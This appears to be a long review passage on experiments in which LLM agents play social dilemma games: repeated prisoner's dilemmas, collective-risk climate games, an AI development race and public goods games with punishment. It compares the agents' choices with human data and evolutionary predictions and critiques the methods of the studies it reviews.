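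A model's sensitivity to wording still affects the strategies it writes. Willis and colleagues used three kinds of prompt in 2025: a plain description of the game, the same description followed by a round of self-criticism, and a story, such as a trade negotiation, that avoided the language of game theory. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cooperative strategies played each other with noise reversing 10% of moves, they averaged 2.07 points a round with the plain prompt and 2.51 with the story. Two tit-for-tat players would average about 2.25 under these conditions, so Claude's plain-prompt strategies did worse than a simple rule known to do poorly under noise, while GPT-4o's plain-prompt strategies averaged 2.62.

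To see which strategies would spread, the team told the models to write aggressive, cooperative or neutral strategies and placed four players of each kind in a population of 12. At each step, a copy of one player replaced another player chosen at random, and players who earned more were more likely to be copied. This continued until only one kind remained. If all three kinds did equally well, the aggressive players would take over in a third of runs. They took over in 4 to 19% of runs without noise, depending on the model and prompt, and in 15 to 37% with noise.

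Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Google models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Across the 12 combinations of model and prompt, aggressive players took over in 2 to 27% of runs without noise. Noise raised this rate in every combination, to between 14 and 40%. When eight of the 12 players started out aggressive and there was noise, aggressive players took over in 52 to 77% of runs. Only three combinations, all using Google models, exceeded the 67% expected from the aggressive players' initial share.

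The direction of the old finding, that noise undermines reciprocity, therefore carries over to written strategies across six models from three companies. This is good evidence, but the result isn't surprising, because the cooperative strategies in the 2025 study mostly worked like tit-for-tat and the models seemed to identify the underlying game even when the prompt presented it as a story about trade.

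These percentages measure how well a model's aggressive strategies do against the same model's cooperative and neutral ones, so they don't rank the models by how cooperative they are. With the plain prompt, GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies almost never cooperated and earned less than half as much as its cooperative ones, so they rarely took over. This doesn't show whether GPT-5.4 Mini would cooperate if it chose the moves itself. Zúñiga Bolívar also had each company's model write the code for its own strategies, so differences between companies may partly reflect how each model programs.

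Reciprocity is harder to sustain in larger groups, where a player sees how many others cooperated but can't retaliate against the one who didn't. In a 2026 study using Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, Willis and colleagues found that copying successful users led larger groups towards mostly selfish strategies and poor results for everyone.

### The right average from the wrong individuals

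All of these experiments compare LLM agents with theory or with other programs. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, compared LLM agents with people, using the networks from a large human experiment. One network was a regular grid of 625 players with 4 neighbours each. The other had 604 players with between 2 and 16 neighbours each. Each round, every player chose either to cooperate or to defect with all their neighbours. A cooperator earned 7 from each cooperating neighbour, and a defector earned 10. Neither earned anything from a neighbour who defected. The prompts called the two choices "green" and "brown" to make the game harder to recognise.

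Nine open-weight models from the Llama, DeepSeek, Qwen and SmolLM families cooperated at very different levels. The team chose the one closest to the human average, a version of Llama 4, for the detailed comparison. Its cooperation fell early and then levelled off, as it had among people. The Llama agents also matched the main human finding by cooperating about equally on even and uneven networks, contrary to many evolutionary models, which predict more cooperation on uneven networks, where a few players have many neighbours.

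The match in average level deserves less credit, because the team had selected the model for it. The individual players matched much less well:

| Fixed network | Average cooperation, people | Average, Llama 4 | Spread, people | Spread, Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular grid | 36.8% | 29.1% | 17.0 | 6.9 |
| Uneven network | 40.5% | 31.4% | 15.8 | 14.8 |

The spread is the standard deviation between players, in percentage points. On the grid, most Llama agents cooperated at nearly the same rate, while people's rates varied widely. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues also simulated players who all cooperated at random with the same probability, equal to the average human cooperation rate. On the uneven network, and on a grid whose connections changed every round, these random players matched the human distribution more closely than the Llama agents did.

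The agents also differed from people in how they responded to their neighbours. After cooperating, they often reacted more strongly than people to the number of neighbours who had cooperated. After defecting on the fixed grid, they reacted in the opposite direction from people. Replacing a fifth of the agents with random players brought some of the measures closer to the human data, but the remaining agents still did not follow a human decision rule.

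This matters most for predicting the effect of an intervention. Imagine two populations, both with 30% cooperation. In the first, an agent's chance of cooperating is 20% plus a third of the share of its neighbours who cooperated last time. In the second, it is 40% *minus* a third of that share. The average cooperation rate alone would not distinguish them. Now suppose a programme persuades a fifth of the agents, scattered evenly, to cooperate all the time. Cooperation among the remaining agents rises to about 36% in the first population but falls to about 26% in the second, where they take advantage of their neighbours' cooperation. Total cooperation ends at 49% in the first and 41% in the second.

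A simulation that matches only the human average could therefore mispredict the effect of a campaign, a subsidy or a rule aimed at particular players. The researcher would first have to check how the agents respond when their neighbours change. The same check is worth doing if the agents will be deployed, though their responses then don't need to resemble those of humans.

### What happens when the agents can talk

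Most rule-based models of repeated games leave out conversation. One exception is *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system* (2026), which finds that simple coded signals can help sustain cooperation on a network even when agents sometimes act at random. But agents in such models can use signals only in the ways the modeller specifies, whereas an LLM agent can make a promise, explain a plan or threaten to retaliate without any new rule.

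Economists use *cheap talk* to mean messages that don't bind anyone or directly change anyone's payoff. In theory, as *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) explains, cheap talk should carry information when the players' interests are sufficiently aligned. In a stag hunt, someone who intends to hunt the stag wants the others to know. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, players want others to expect them to cooperate whether or not they intend to, so a selfish listener should ignore the message.

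In Madmoun and Lahlou's 2025 stag hunt, one-word messages raised cooperation from 0% to 96.7%, which fits this theory. Groups of two pairs of related models cooperated 52.2% of the time even without messages, and always with them. GPT-4o and o1-preview also went from no cooperation to complete coordination.

The same study also let agents send messages in the public goods game with punishment, where interests conflict. Contributions rose from 48% to 71% of the tokens, but average earnings fell from 184.4 to 127.5. Madmoun and Lahlou explain that agents who signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment. When they raised the multiplier on the common pot from 1.6 to 4, agents with messages contributed everything. With four players, however, a multiplier of 4 returns each contributed token in full to its owner, so players lose nothing by contributing and this version isn't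 a social dilemma.

The reported average earnings of 480 in these runs are also puzzling, because each of the four players would earn 800 if all of them gave 20 tokens in each of ten rounds at the higher multiplier. Either the agents heavily punished players who had given everything, or the runs with messages were scored differently from the others. Until that is clear, the rise in contributions is more trustworthy than the fall in earnings.

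Conversation can also change how people treat an LLM agent. Anwar and Georgalos had 234 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas with an 80% chance of another round, most of them against GPT-5.2. Participants cooperated in 49% of rounds when they couldn't chat, 84% when they could chat once before the game, and 85% when they could chat before every round. The extra chats may have added so little because GPT-5.2 gave people few reasons to renegotiate. It nearly always opened with cooperation, rarely defected first and played much like tit-for-tat, although it punished defections for longer than people did.

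## Do language model agents respond to changed stakes as incentive models predict?

People mostly use incentive models to predict how behavior will change when incentives change. If a fine doubles or a disaster becomes more likely, the model gives the new best response, which a policymaker can compare with the old one. An LLM agent that cooperates at a plausible rate under one set of payoffs might still cooperate at that rate when the payoffs change. Several studies from 2026 test for this by changing the stakes while keeping most of the prompt the same.

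### A disaster with a known probability

Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced the collective-risk game in 2008 to study cooperation on climate change. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool, and everyone then sees what the others gave. If the pool reaches 120 units by the end, all players keep whatever they didn't contribute. If it falls short, they all lose what they kept with probability p.

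An equal split of the target is 20 units per player, or 2 per round. There are two outcomes to compare:

- Everyone contributes 20 and the pool reaches 120, so each player keeps 20 for certain.
- Nobody contributes and the pool misses the target, so each player keeps (1 − p) × 40 on average.

Reaching the target is better for the group when 20 > (1 − p) × 40, or when the risk p is above ½. At 10% risk, contributing nothing is worth 36 units on average, so paying to prevent the disaster wastes money. At 90% risk, contributing nothing is worth only 4 units on average.

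The prediction for individual players is a little looser. Everyone giving nothing is a Nash equilibrium at any risk p below 100%, because one player can give at most 40 units and can't reach the target alone. When p is at least ½, everyone giving 20 is also an equilibrium. Below that, no equilibrium reaches the target, because even a player whose contribution would decide the outcome should give no more than p × 40, which is 4 units at 10% risk. Selfish players might therefore give nothing at high risk, but they shouldn't give 20 at low risk. People moved in the predicted direction in Milinski's experiment, where half of the groups reached the target at 90% risk and none did at 10%.

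### Nearly the same contribution at every risk

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, ran 3,950 of these games with five production models. All five are smaller or older than the best models of late 2026. In self-play, each model gave the following amounts per player:

| Model | No risk | 10% risk | 90% risk | Games reaching the target | Share of best possible payoff lost |
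|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Best for the group* | *0* | *0* | *20* | – | *0%* |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.6 | 21.2 | 98% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 100% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 20.0 | 19.8 | 70% | 25% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 18.4 | 2% | 57% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 31.9 | 38.2 | 100% | 80% |

The last two columns cover all 11 risk levels the team tested, from 0 to 100%. Four models gave almost the same amount at 10% risk as at 90%. Grok 4.20 gave more at 90%, but the difference largely disappeared when the team reran the prompt, so it probably wasn't a response to the risk.

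How often a group reaches the target is a poor measure of how well it plays. Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite both always succeeded, but Grok's groups usually filled the pool by about round seven and then contributed another 13 units per player with no benefit. Qwen3-235B's agents gave 2 units a round for nine rounds, then nearly all gave nothing in the tenth. Although this resembles the last-round defection expected from backward reasoning, the agents seem to have responded to the round number and not to the state of the pool. They skipped the contribution as often when it was needed as when the others' usual contributions would have been enough.

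Giving 20 units at 10% risk isn't necessarily a mistake, because a player who badly wants to avoid getting nothing could prefer a certain 20 to a 90% chance of 40. But when there is no risk, neither attitude to risk nor concern for the other players explains giving, since the others gain nothing from it. Only GPT-5.6 Luna kept its units in that case.

### An aim the prompt never stated

An agent might give 20 units at zero risk because it doesn't understand that the units are wasted. It might also be pursuing an aim that the prompt only suggests, such as helping the group reach its target. Or it might contribute a fair share by default to anything that resembles a group project, even when the prompt gives it a different aim.

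The basic prompt made it quite likely that the models would pursue an aim it didn't state. It called the pool a "climate account", stated that the group "must" reach the target and gave players no personal goal. It also contained two hints at an equal split. Deleting those hints didn't reduce any model's contributions, and Qwen3-235B's nearly doubled. Most of the giving at zero risk also remained after neutral language replaced the climate story and the word "must".

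Stating an aim had a much larger effect. The team kept the neutral wording and added that "the only thing that matters to you is your own final cash payoff". The table shows the average contribution per player.

| Model | No risk, no aim stated | No risk, aim stated | 10% risk, aim stated | 90% risk, aim stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
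| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite therefore gave at zero risk mostly because the prompt hadn't stated an aim. Once it did, they could tell that contributions were pointless. But at 10% risk they gave 20 units again, which suggests either that they default to the fair share or that they are extremely cautious. GPT-5.6 Luna behaved much as the incentive model predicts, giving little at low risk and the fair share at high risk. The study can't show whether it switches near 50% risk, because the team tested the stated aim only at 0, 10 and 90%.

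The team tested only one wording of the aim, a selfish one. Telling the models to maximise the group's payoff should also stop contributions at zero risk. Testing that instruction would show whether the aim has to be selfish or just clear.

### Correct answers that didn't change play

To check whether the models understood the stakes, Huynh and colleagues repeated the basic game at 10, 50 and 90% risk and questioned one player in separate calls whose answers never entered the game. All five models answered every question about the rules correctly. The researchers also asked whether a player gets more cash on average by contributing 2 each round and reaching the target or by contributing nothing and missing it. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered correctly every time, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite 99% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 84%.

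These three models hardly acted on their answers. At 10% risk, 97% of their answers in rounds one and five were that contributing nothing pays more. The players who gave those answers still contributed 20.1 units on average, compared with 20.3 at 90% risk.

The models were asked the questions under the basic prompt, which didn't tell players to maximise their cash. An agent that wants the group to succeed can correctly say that keeping its money pays more and then contribute anyway, so contributing doesn't necessarily show a failure to act on that answer. The results with a stated aim are better evidence of a gap between the models' answers and their choices, since Claude and Gemini still gave 20 units at 10% risk when only their own cash was supposed to matter. But the team didn't ask the value question under that prompt, and a very cautious player could give the same answers and still contribute.

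The model also had much less to reason about than a player would. The question described two complete outcomes for it to compare, whereas a player has to work out which outcomes are possible and how the others will respond.

All 90 times it was asked, Qwen3-235B answered that contributing nothing earns more, even at 90% risk, where that is clearly wrong. It may have misinterpreted the comparison, but its play didn't match its answers either, since it contributed about 18 units throughout.

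### Partners who make every contribution a waste

In self-play, it is hard to tell whether an agent is responding to the stakes or to copies of itself. Huynh and colleagues therefore placed one LLM agent with five partners scripted to follow the same fixed rule. The agent's best response is to give nothing if the partners always give 0, because the pool can't reach 120, and also if they always give 4, because the pool reaches 120 without the agent's help.

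The models gave something in every one of these 500 games. Judging them by that alone would be harsh, because an agent doesn't know at first that its partners are scripted, so it could reasonably contribute early to encourage them. But after about six rounds, an agent could tell from the history that nothing it does can affect the outcome. The table shows the average total each agent gave, with the amount it gave after that point in brackets.

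| Model | Partners always give 4 | Partners always give 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.3 (1.1) | 7.8 (0.1) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 10.9 (0.0) | 13.9 (0.2) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.5 (0.0) | 8.5 (0.0) |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.4 (8.1) | 29.9 (12.1) |
| Grok 4.20 | 32.9 (16.2) | 30.7 (11.1) |

The first three models almost completely stopped contributing once it was useless, so they can infer the state of the game from the history even though the prompt didn't display the running total. Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 kept contributing. They may have failed to add up the pool, or added it up and contributed anyway.

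Four of the five models, all except Grok, clearly adjusted to their partners. Across the games with partners who always gave 0, 2 or 4, the type of partner explained 69 to 92% of the variation in what these four gave. Risk explained at most 5%, including any effect that depended on the partner, whereas it would explain half of the variation for an agent that always chose the best response. A researcher who saw only how these models reacted to partners might conclude that they respond to incentives in general and expect them to respond to a change in risk too.

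### Which models spread when agents copy success

Evolutionary models also predict which behaviour spreads, and the games provide enough payoffs to test this with LLM agents. Huynh and colleagues had every pair of LLMs play together in various proportions. They then simulated a population in which agents may copy the LLM of a randomly chosen agent, and are more likely to if that agent earns more.

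Players in the same group share a pool and a lottery, so whoever contributes less always earns more. When the whole population was a single group of six, copying therefore favoured Qwen3-235B, which contributed the least because of its last-round habit. At 90% risk, groups formed this way reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% if each model were equally common.

In a population of 30 that mixed at random, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did best at 50% and 90% risk. If one Qwen agent joins 29 Gemini agents, it often causes its own group of six to miss the target, since groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. But each Gemini agent has only a 17% chance of being in that group, and those in other groups keep their 20 units. In a population of six, every Gemini agent would share the loss. At 10% risk, Qwen did best in both populations.

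Evolutionary theorists had already shown that copying within a very small population can favour behaviour that hurts the whole group. That result holds here because it depends on the payoffs and the population size, not on how the agents choose. The winner is less certain and could change if the team removed one of the models or made agents less sensitive to differences in earnings.

### A race with a predicted turning point

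In another test, the choice is between speed and safety. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had LLM agents play companies in a race to develop AI. In each round, a company advances 1 step if it chooses Safe and 1.5 steps if it chooses Unsafe, which also earns more in that round. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each one. The leader wins 100 points, or tied companies share them. But a winner may then lose everything, with probability

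maximum risk × (unsafe rounds ÷ all rounds).

The maximum risk is 10% (low), 60% (medium) or 90% (high). Over nine rounds, two companies that always choose Safe earn 59 points each. If one of them always chose Unsafe instead, it would win the race and expect about 109 points at low risk, 49 at medium risk and 12 at high risk.

The evolutionary model for this game has four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two versions of tit-for-tat, one that opens with Safe and one that opens with Unsafe. The most common strategy is always Unsafe at low risk, tit-for-tat opening with Unsafe at medium risk, and tit-for-tat opening with Safe at high risk. Two players who both use the Unsafe-opening version copy each other's unsafe choices until the race ends. The model therefore predicts that 99.2% of choices will be unsafe at low risk, 98.0% at medium risk and 1.9% at high risk.

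In a pilot study published in August 2026, a small Qwen model made no unsafe choices at any of the three levels when the story in the prompt was about technology companies. Under the same rules but with other stories, its share of unsafe choices ranged from 0 to about 33%.

Pham and colleagues warn that the two figures measure different things, so the gap between them may not mean the prediction failed. The 99.2% describes a population after many agents have copied the strategies that earned more, while the 0% describes one model answering a prompt, with no copying to replace its strategy with a more successful one. A fairer test would enter several LLM agents into a copying process, as in the collective-risk study, or compare the Qwen agent with the best response to a particular opponent.

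### Could the model follow the race at all?

Pham and colleagues also tested whether the model understood the game. They put 41 kinds of question to Qwen2.5-7B, collected 685 answers and scored them by the skill involved:

| Skill | Correct |
|---|---|
| Looking up the payoff for one round | 100.0% |
| Recalling a rule | 97.4% |
| Working out the final result | 53.3% |
| Reconstructing the current state from the history | 37.0% |
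| Updating the state after a move | 22.2% |
| Calculating an expected payoff | 16.7% |

To respond to risk, an agent must be able to answer the difficult questions. For example, after four safe rounds and two unsafe ones, a company has advanced 7 steps, and at the high risk level it would have a 30% chance of losing everything if it won. An agent that can't calculate this may recite every rule correctly without knowing how much it would risk by playing another unsafe round. When the question included a verified calculation, overall accuracy rose from 52.1% to 75.6%, so arithmetic was a large part of the problem.

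In a separate check linked to the pilot, the model updated the state correctly only 12.5% of the time, so the flat 0% is poor evidence of either a preference for safety or indifference to risk.

More capable models did respond to risk. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time at low risk and almost never at high risk. It chose Unsafe 33% of the time on average over the first five rounds, which suggests that it also played mostly safe at medium risk, if the team tested the three levels equally often. Its behavior would then change in the direction the evolutionary model predicts, but between 10 and 60% risk instead of between 60 and 90%. Two Gemini Flash models also responded strongly to risk, while GPT-5-nano mostly played safe.

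The human benchmark doesn't match the evolutionary model either. The model predicts that unsafe play collapses between the medium and high risk levels, but in the earlier experiment by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, people's choices showed no clear difference between the two. The opponent's previous move was the best predictor of a person's choice. Someone using Claude Opus 5 as a stand-in for people would probably overstate how much a change in risk affects their choices.

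### Assigned roles against visible payoffs

Pham and colleagues found that a one-line description of the company's executive in the prompt could affect play more than the risk itself. Changing the executive from very cautious to very willing to take risks raised unsafe play by 50.5 to 98.3 percentage points across seven models. Human players' own attitudes to risk, measured before the game, had almost no relation to how they played, so an assigned personality works more like an instruction than like a human trait.

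In *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026) directly compared the effects of roles and payoffs on agents' choices. Four agents played an industrialist, a government, an environmental activist and a citizen, each choosing between a green option and one that favoured pollution. Everyone choosing the green option was a Nash equilibrium in 41 of the 53 scenarios, and everyone choosing the polluting option was one in the other 12. The experimenters varied whether the agents received a description of their role's motives and whether they saw the full payoff table.

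With role descriptions, the agents almost never reached the polluting equilibrium, even when the table showed that it paid. Without the descriptions, the results depended on the model:

| Model | Polluting scenarios, payoffs shown | Green scenarios, payoffs hidden | Green scenarios, payoffs shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65% | 95.6% | 52.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 90% | 96.1% | 16.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 97.6% | 93.2% |
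| Mistral-7B | 0% | 98.0% | 50.2% |

Each figure is the share of runs that ended in a Nash equilibrium. Manoranjan and Gaikwad describe the Qwen results in the polluting scenarios as payoff-aligned behaviour, but the last column makes this hard to accept. If Qwen2.5-32B had started following the payoffs, it should also have reached an equilibrium in the green scenarios, where the payoffs favoured the green choice. Instead, its success rate there fell from 96.1% to 16.6%. The table of numbers and the instruction to act strategically may have pushed it towards whichever choice looked selfish. The payoff table also listed four payoffs for each of 16 outcomes, which is a lot for a model of this size to work through.

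The measure exaggerates some of these differences because one agent can keep the whole group of four from reaching an equilibrium. If each agent independently made the right choice 64% of the time, the group would reach the equilibrium in only about 17% of runs. Similarly, an activist who always campaigns prevents the polluting outcome, even if the industrialist follows the payoffs exactly.

The descriptions also gave the agents a second aim. An activist that campaigns even though it lowers its payoff may be following its description, and the prompt has no instruction on whether the description or the payoff table takes priority. These are small models, well behind those of late 2026, and a stronger model might weigh the two better. But it still couldn't tell which one the designer meant to put first. This problem is common in simulations that cast agents as regulators, companies and voters.

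### The same game in larger numbers

Scaling all the payoffs in a game by the same factor shouldn't change how a rational agent plays. If every penalty in a prisoner's dilemma is ten times larger, the relative advantage of each choice is unchanged, so the best responses and equilibria stay the same. Any change in behaviour must therefore come from something other than the game's incentives.

In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) multiplied the penalties in a prisoner's dilemma by ten factors, from 0.01 to 1,000. Before scaling, each player loses 2 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the cooperator loses 10. Five models played 10,000 ten-round games against copies of themselves, in five languages, with each agent told it was either cooperative or selfish.

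| Model | Lowest cooperation at any scale | Highest | Effect of "cooperative" over "selfish", factors up to 0.1 | Same effect, factors of 0.25 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% | −22 points | +21 points |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3-235B | 40% | 49% | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% | −44 | −30 |

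Every model's cooperation changed with the scale of the stakes, but the direction differed between models. They don't resemble people here either, since people usually respond modestly to larger stakes and tend to shift in the same direction within a game. In Huynh and colleagues' earlier study (December 2025), GPT-4o defected more when the penalties were small, Mistral Large did the opposite, and Claude 3.5 Haiku showed no consistent trend.

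Payoff scale does matter in some evolutionary models. Suppose an agent copies another with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.1d)), where d is how much more the other earns. A difference of 4 gives a 60% chance of copying. Multiplying the payoffs by ten raises the difference to 40 and the chance to 98%, so successful strategies spread more reliably. In this game, that helps agents that always defect take over. The LLM agents as a group instead defected less at larger scales, mostly because of GPT-5.4 Nano and Grok 4.20. As in the AI race, the simulated agents copy each other and the LLM agents never do, so this isn't strictly a failed prediction.

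The models responded more sensibly when the real incentive changed. The 2025 study also included a public goods game in which three players could each contribute 10 tokens. Contributing reduced a player's own payoff by 6.3 tokens when the common pot was multiplied by 1.1, but by only 0.3 when it was multiplied by 2.9. All three models generally contributed more when the loss was smaller. A selfish player would contribute nothing in either case, so the models responded to the incentive but did not play the best response.

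Agents often cooperated more when the prompt told them to be selfish, which is the strangest result in the table. Han and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including differences in training and the way models process small decimals, but their experiment can't distinguish between them. A simpler possibility is that some models read the penalties as rewards. The four numbers would then still form a prisoner's dilemma, but with the options reversed. The option the researchers count as cooperation would give 10 or 2, and the other would give 6 or 0, so a selfish agent would choose the first option and a cooperative agent would choose the second.

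There is some evidence that agents misread penalties as rewards. The 2025 study reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed to maximise its penalties when they were small and the prompt was in Vietnamese. In the later study, the Chinese and Arabic prompts listed penalties but told the agent to maximise a reward. Two languages out of five can't produce an average reversal of 68 points by themselves, so Qwen3-235B must also have misread some of the other prompts if this explanation is right. A researcher could test it by subtracting every penalty from 10 and presenting the results as earnings, which would leave the incentives unchanged. If selfish agents then defected more than cooperative ones, the reversal would have been a reading error and not a response to the stakes.

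## Do punishment and regulation work on language model agents as models predict?

When a modeller adds a fine to a rule-based simulation, the program subtracts it from the agent's payoff, and an agent that maximises its payoff will respond. An LLM agent learns about the fine only if the prompt mentions it. Even then, the fine can deter the agent only if the agent notices it, values what it takes away and connects the loss with its own actions. Experiments with LLM agents have found problems with all three conditions.

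### What punishment does in human groups

Many people, unlike selfish calculating agents, will pay to punish free-riders, and this can keep contributions high. In the human data that Teo uses as a benchmark, punishment raised average contributions in the final round of the public goods game from 3.0 to 15.2 of 20 tokens.

Punishment doesn't help every group. Some people punish those who contribute, which is called antisocial punishment. In 2008, Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter found that its frequency varies between societies. Fatas and Mateu (2015), in *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas*, ran the game in Southern Europe, where antisocial punishment is common, and found that it damaged cooperation. Punishment still worked there when they changed the rules so that the smallest contribution determined what the group received. Societies with more antisocial punishment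 usually cooperate less, but *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* cautions that this is only a correlation, so low cooperation could result from antisocial punishment rather than cause it.

Punishment also reduces the group's total tokens. Usually, a player spends one token to remove three from the target, so the group loses four. According to *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, these losses sometimes outweigh the gains from cooperation. LLM agents may therefore still resemble some human groups even if punishment fails among them.

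### Choosing a group with sanctions

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapted a human experiment by Özgür Gürerk and colleagues in which players choose whether to join a group that allows sanctions. In each of 15 rounds, each of seven copies of a model chooses one of two groups, then decides how many of its 20 tokens to contribute to that group's pot. The members of each group split 1.6 times their pot equally. In one group, members can then spend tokens to reward or punish one another. Each token spent on reward gives the target 1 token, and each token spent on punishment takes away 3.

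If all seven agents join the sanctioning group, each contributed token returns 0.23 tokens to the agent that contributed it, so an agent that contributes nothing instead of 20 tokens gains 15.4. If each of the other six agents spends one token on punishing this free-rider, it loses 18 tokens, more than it gained by not contributing. If they each spent one token on rewarding a contributor instead, it would receive only 6 tokens, less than it could gain by free-riding.

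| Players | Average contribution | Chose the sanctioning group | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| *People* | *18.3* | *92.9% (final rounds)* | *1.66* |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
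| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 |

The o1 and o3 models are reasoning models. The team ran all nine versions in early 2025, and all are far behind the models of late 2026. Contributions followed four patterns:

- The four conventional models established high contributions and maintained them.
- o1-mini's contributions declined to zero.
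- o3-mini at low and medium effort stayed close to a fixed amount, such as 10 tokens.
- o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort swung between cooperating and defecting.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning doesn't necessarily lead to cooperation and may impair it. Their data support the first claim better than the second. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, and two of them were run only once. When only the reasoning effort of o3-mini was increased, average contributions rose from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens, although the last figure comes from one of the single runs.

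The study also can't show whether sanctions caused the contributions, because the agents chose their own group. GPT-4o-mini joined the sanctioning group 59% of the time and gave 14.9 tokens, while o3-mini at medium effort always joined and gave 11.1. A version without a sanctioning group would show how much each model contributes anyway.

Even where the agents' results resembled people's, the process behind them was different. People punished more than they rewarded, while the conventional models hardly punished at all, so punishment would have done little to deter free-riders among them. The prompts also gave the agents no goal, so it is unclear whether losing tokens mattered to them.

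### A threat missing from the prompt

In a June 2026 study, Teo added a punishment stage to the ten-round public goods game played by Qwen 2.5 models. The table shows average contributions in the final round. The last column shows how much more punishment a player received for each extra token it contributed, so a positive number means players who contributed more were punished more.

| Model size (parameters) | Without punishment | With punishment | Extra punishment per token given |
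|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 9.8 | 9.5 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 billion | 13.0 | 10.8 | 0.62 |
| 3 billion | 11.5 | 9.1 | −0.01 |
| 7 billion | 15.6 | 13.6 | 0.54 |
| 14 billion | 12.5 | 10.3 | 0.41 |
| 32 billion | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.25 |

Contributions fell slightly at every model size, whereas among people they rose by about 12 tokens. Three of the models punished the wrong players, and only the largest clearly targeted those who gave little. Among people, antisocial punishment can be a free-rider's revenge for being punished, but Teo found almost no link between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it dealt in the next.

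The prompts may explain much of this. None of the contribution prompts that Teo printed mentions that other players can punish. Since a model retains nothing between calls, an agent with these prompts would not know about the threat when deciding how much to give. The punishment prompt lists only the current round's contributions, so an agent had no record of an earlier punishment to avenge. A perfectly rational program with the same inputs would also have ignored the threat.

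Teo also tested whether the name of the sanction mattered. The sanction was a "deduction" in the main runs and a "fee", "points" or "punishment" in others. No name consistently raised or lowered contributions across model sizes. But the 14-billion-parameter model contributed 5.9 tokens when the sanction was called "points" and 10.7 when it was called "punishment", a larger difference than the punishment stage had made. This makes it hard to accept Teo's view that the economic cost of the sanction, rather than its name, explains the lower contributions.

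The harness also recorded zero punishment when it couldn't find a number in a model's reply, so the amounts in the data are a lower bound. Teo argues that this hardly affects the results on targeting and retaliation, but spurious zeros would tend to weaken both. Teo warns that the targeting result changed with the wording and needs replication. Because of these problems and the age and size of the models, the study is weak evidence about how LLM agents respond to punishment they know about.

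### Managers, private sanctions and coded fines

Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, tested somewhat newer models in June 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 and Qwen Plus. Five agents, each instructed to maximise its own earnings, played 20 rounds of a public goods game in which one of them could be a manager. The manager saw what everyone gave and could spend up to 10 tokens on punishment and 10 on rewards each round. Each token lowered or raised the target's payoff by 3. A worker gains 13.6 tokens by giving nothing instead of 20, so five tokens of punishment are enough to deter it, and the manager can deter two full free-riders per round.

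Without a manager, Grok contributed in 16% of rounds and Qwen in none. With a manager, Grok contributed in every round and Qwen in 56 to 76%, depending on how the group got its manager. Seyedin and colleagues attribute the increase to enforcement, but the groups with a manager could also talk, and talking alone raised Grok to 95% and Qwen to 62%. These percentages count any contribution, even a single token. Chance also seems to have played a large part, because in a second batch of runs without talk or a manager, Grok contributed in 4.5% of rounds instead of 16%, and Gemini in 55.5% instead of 96%.

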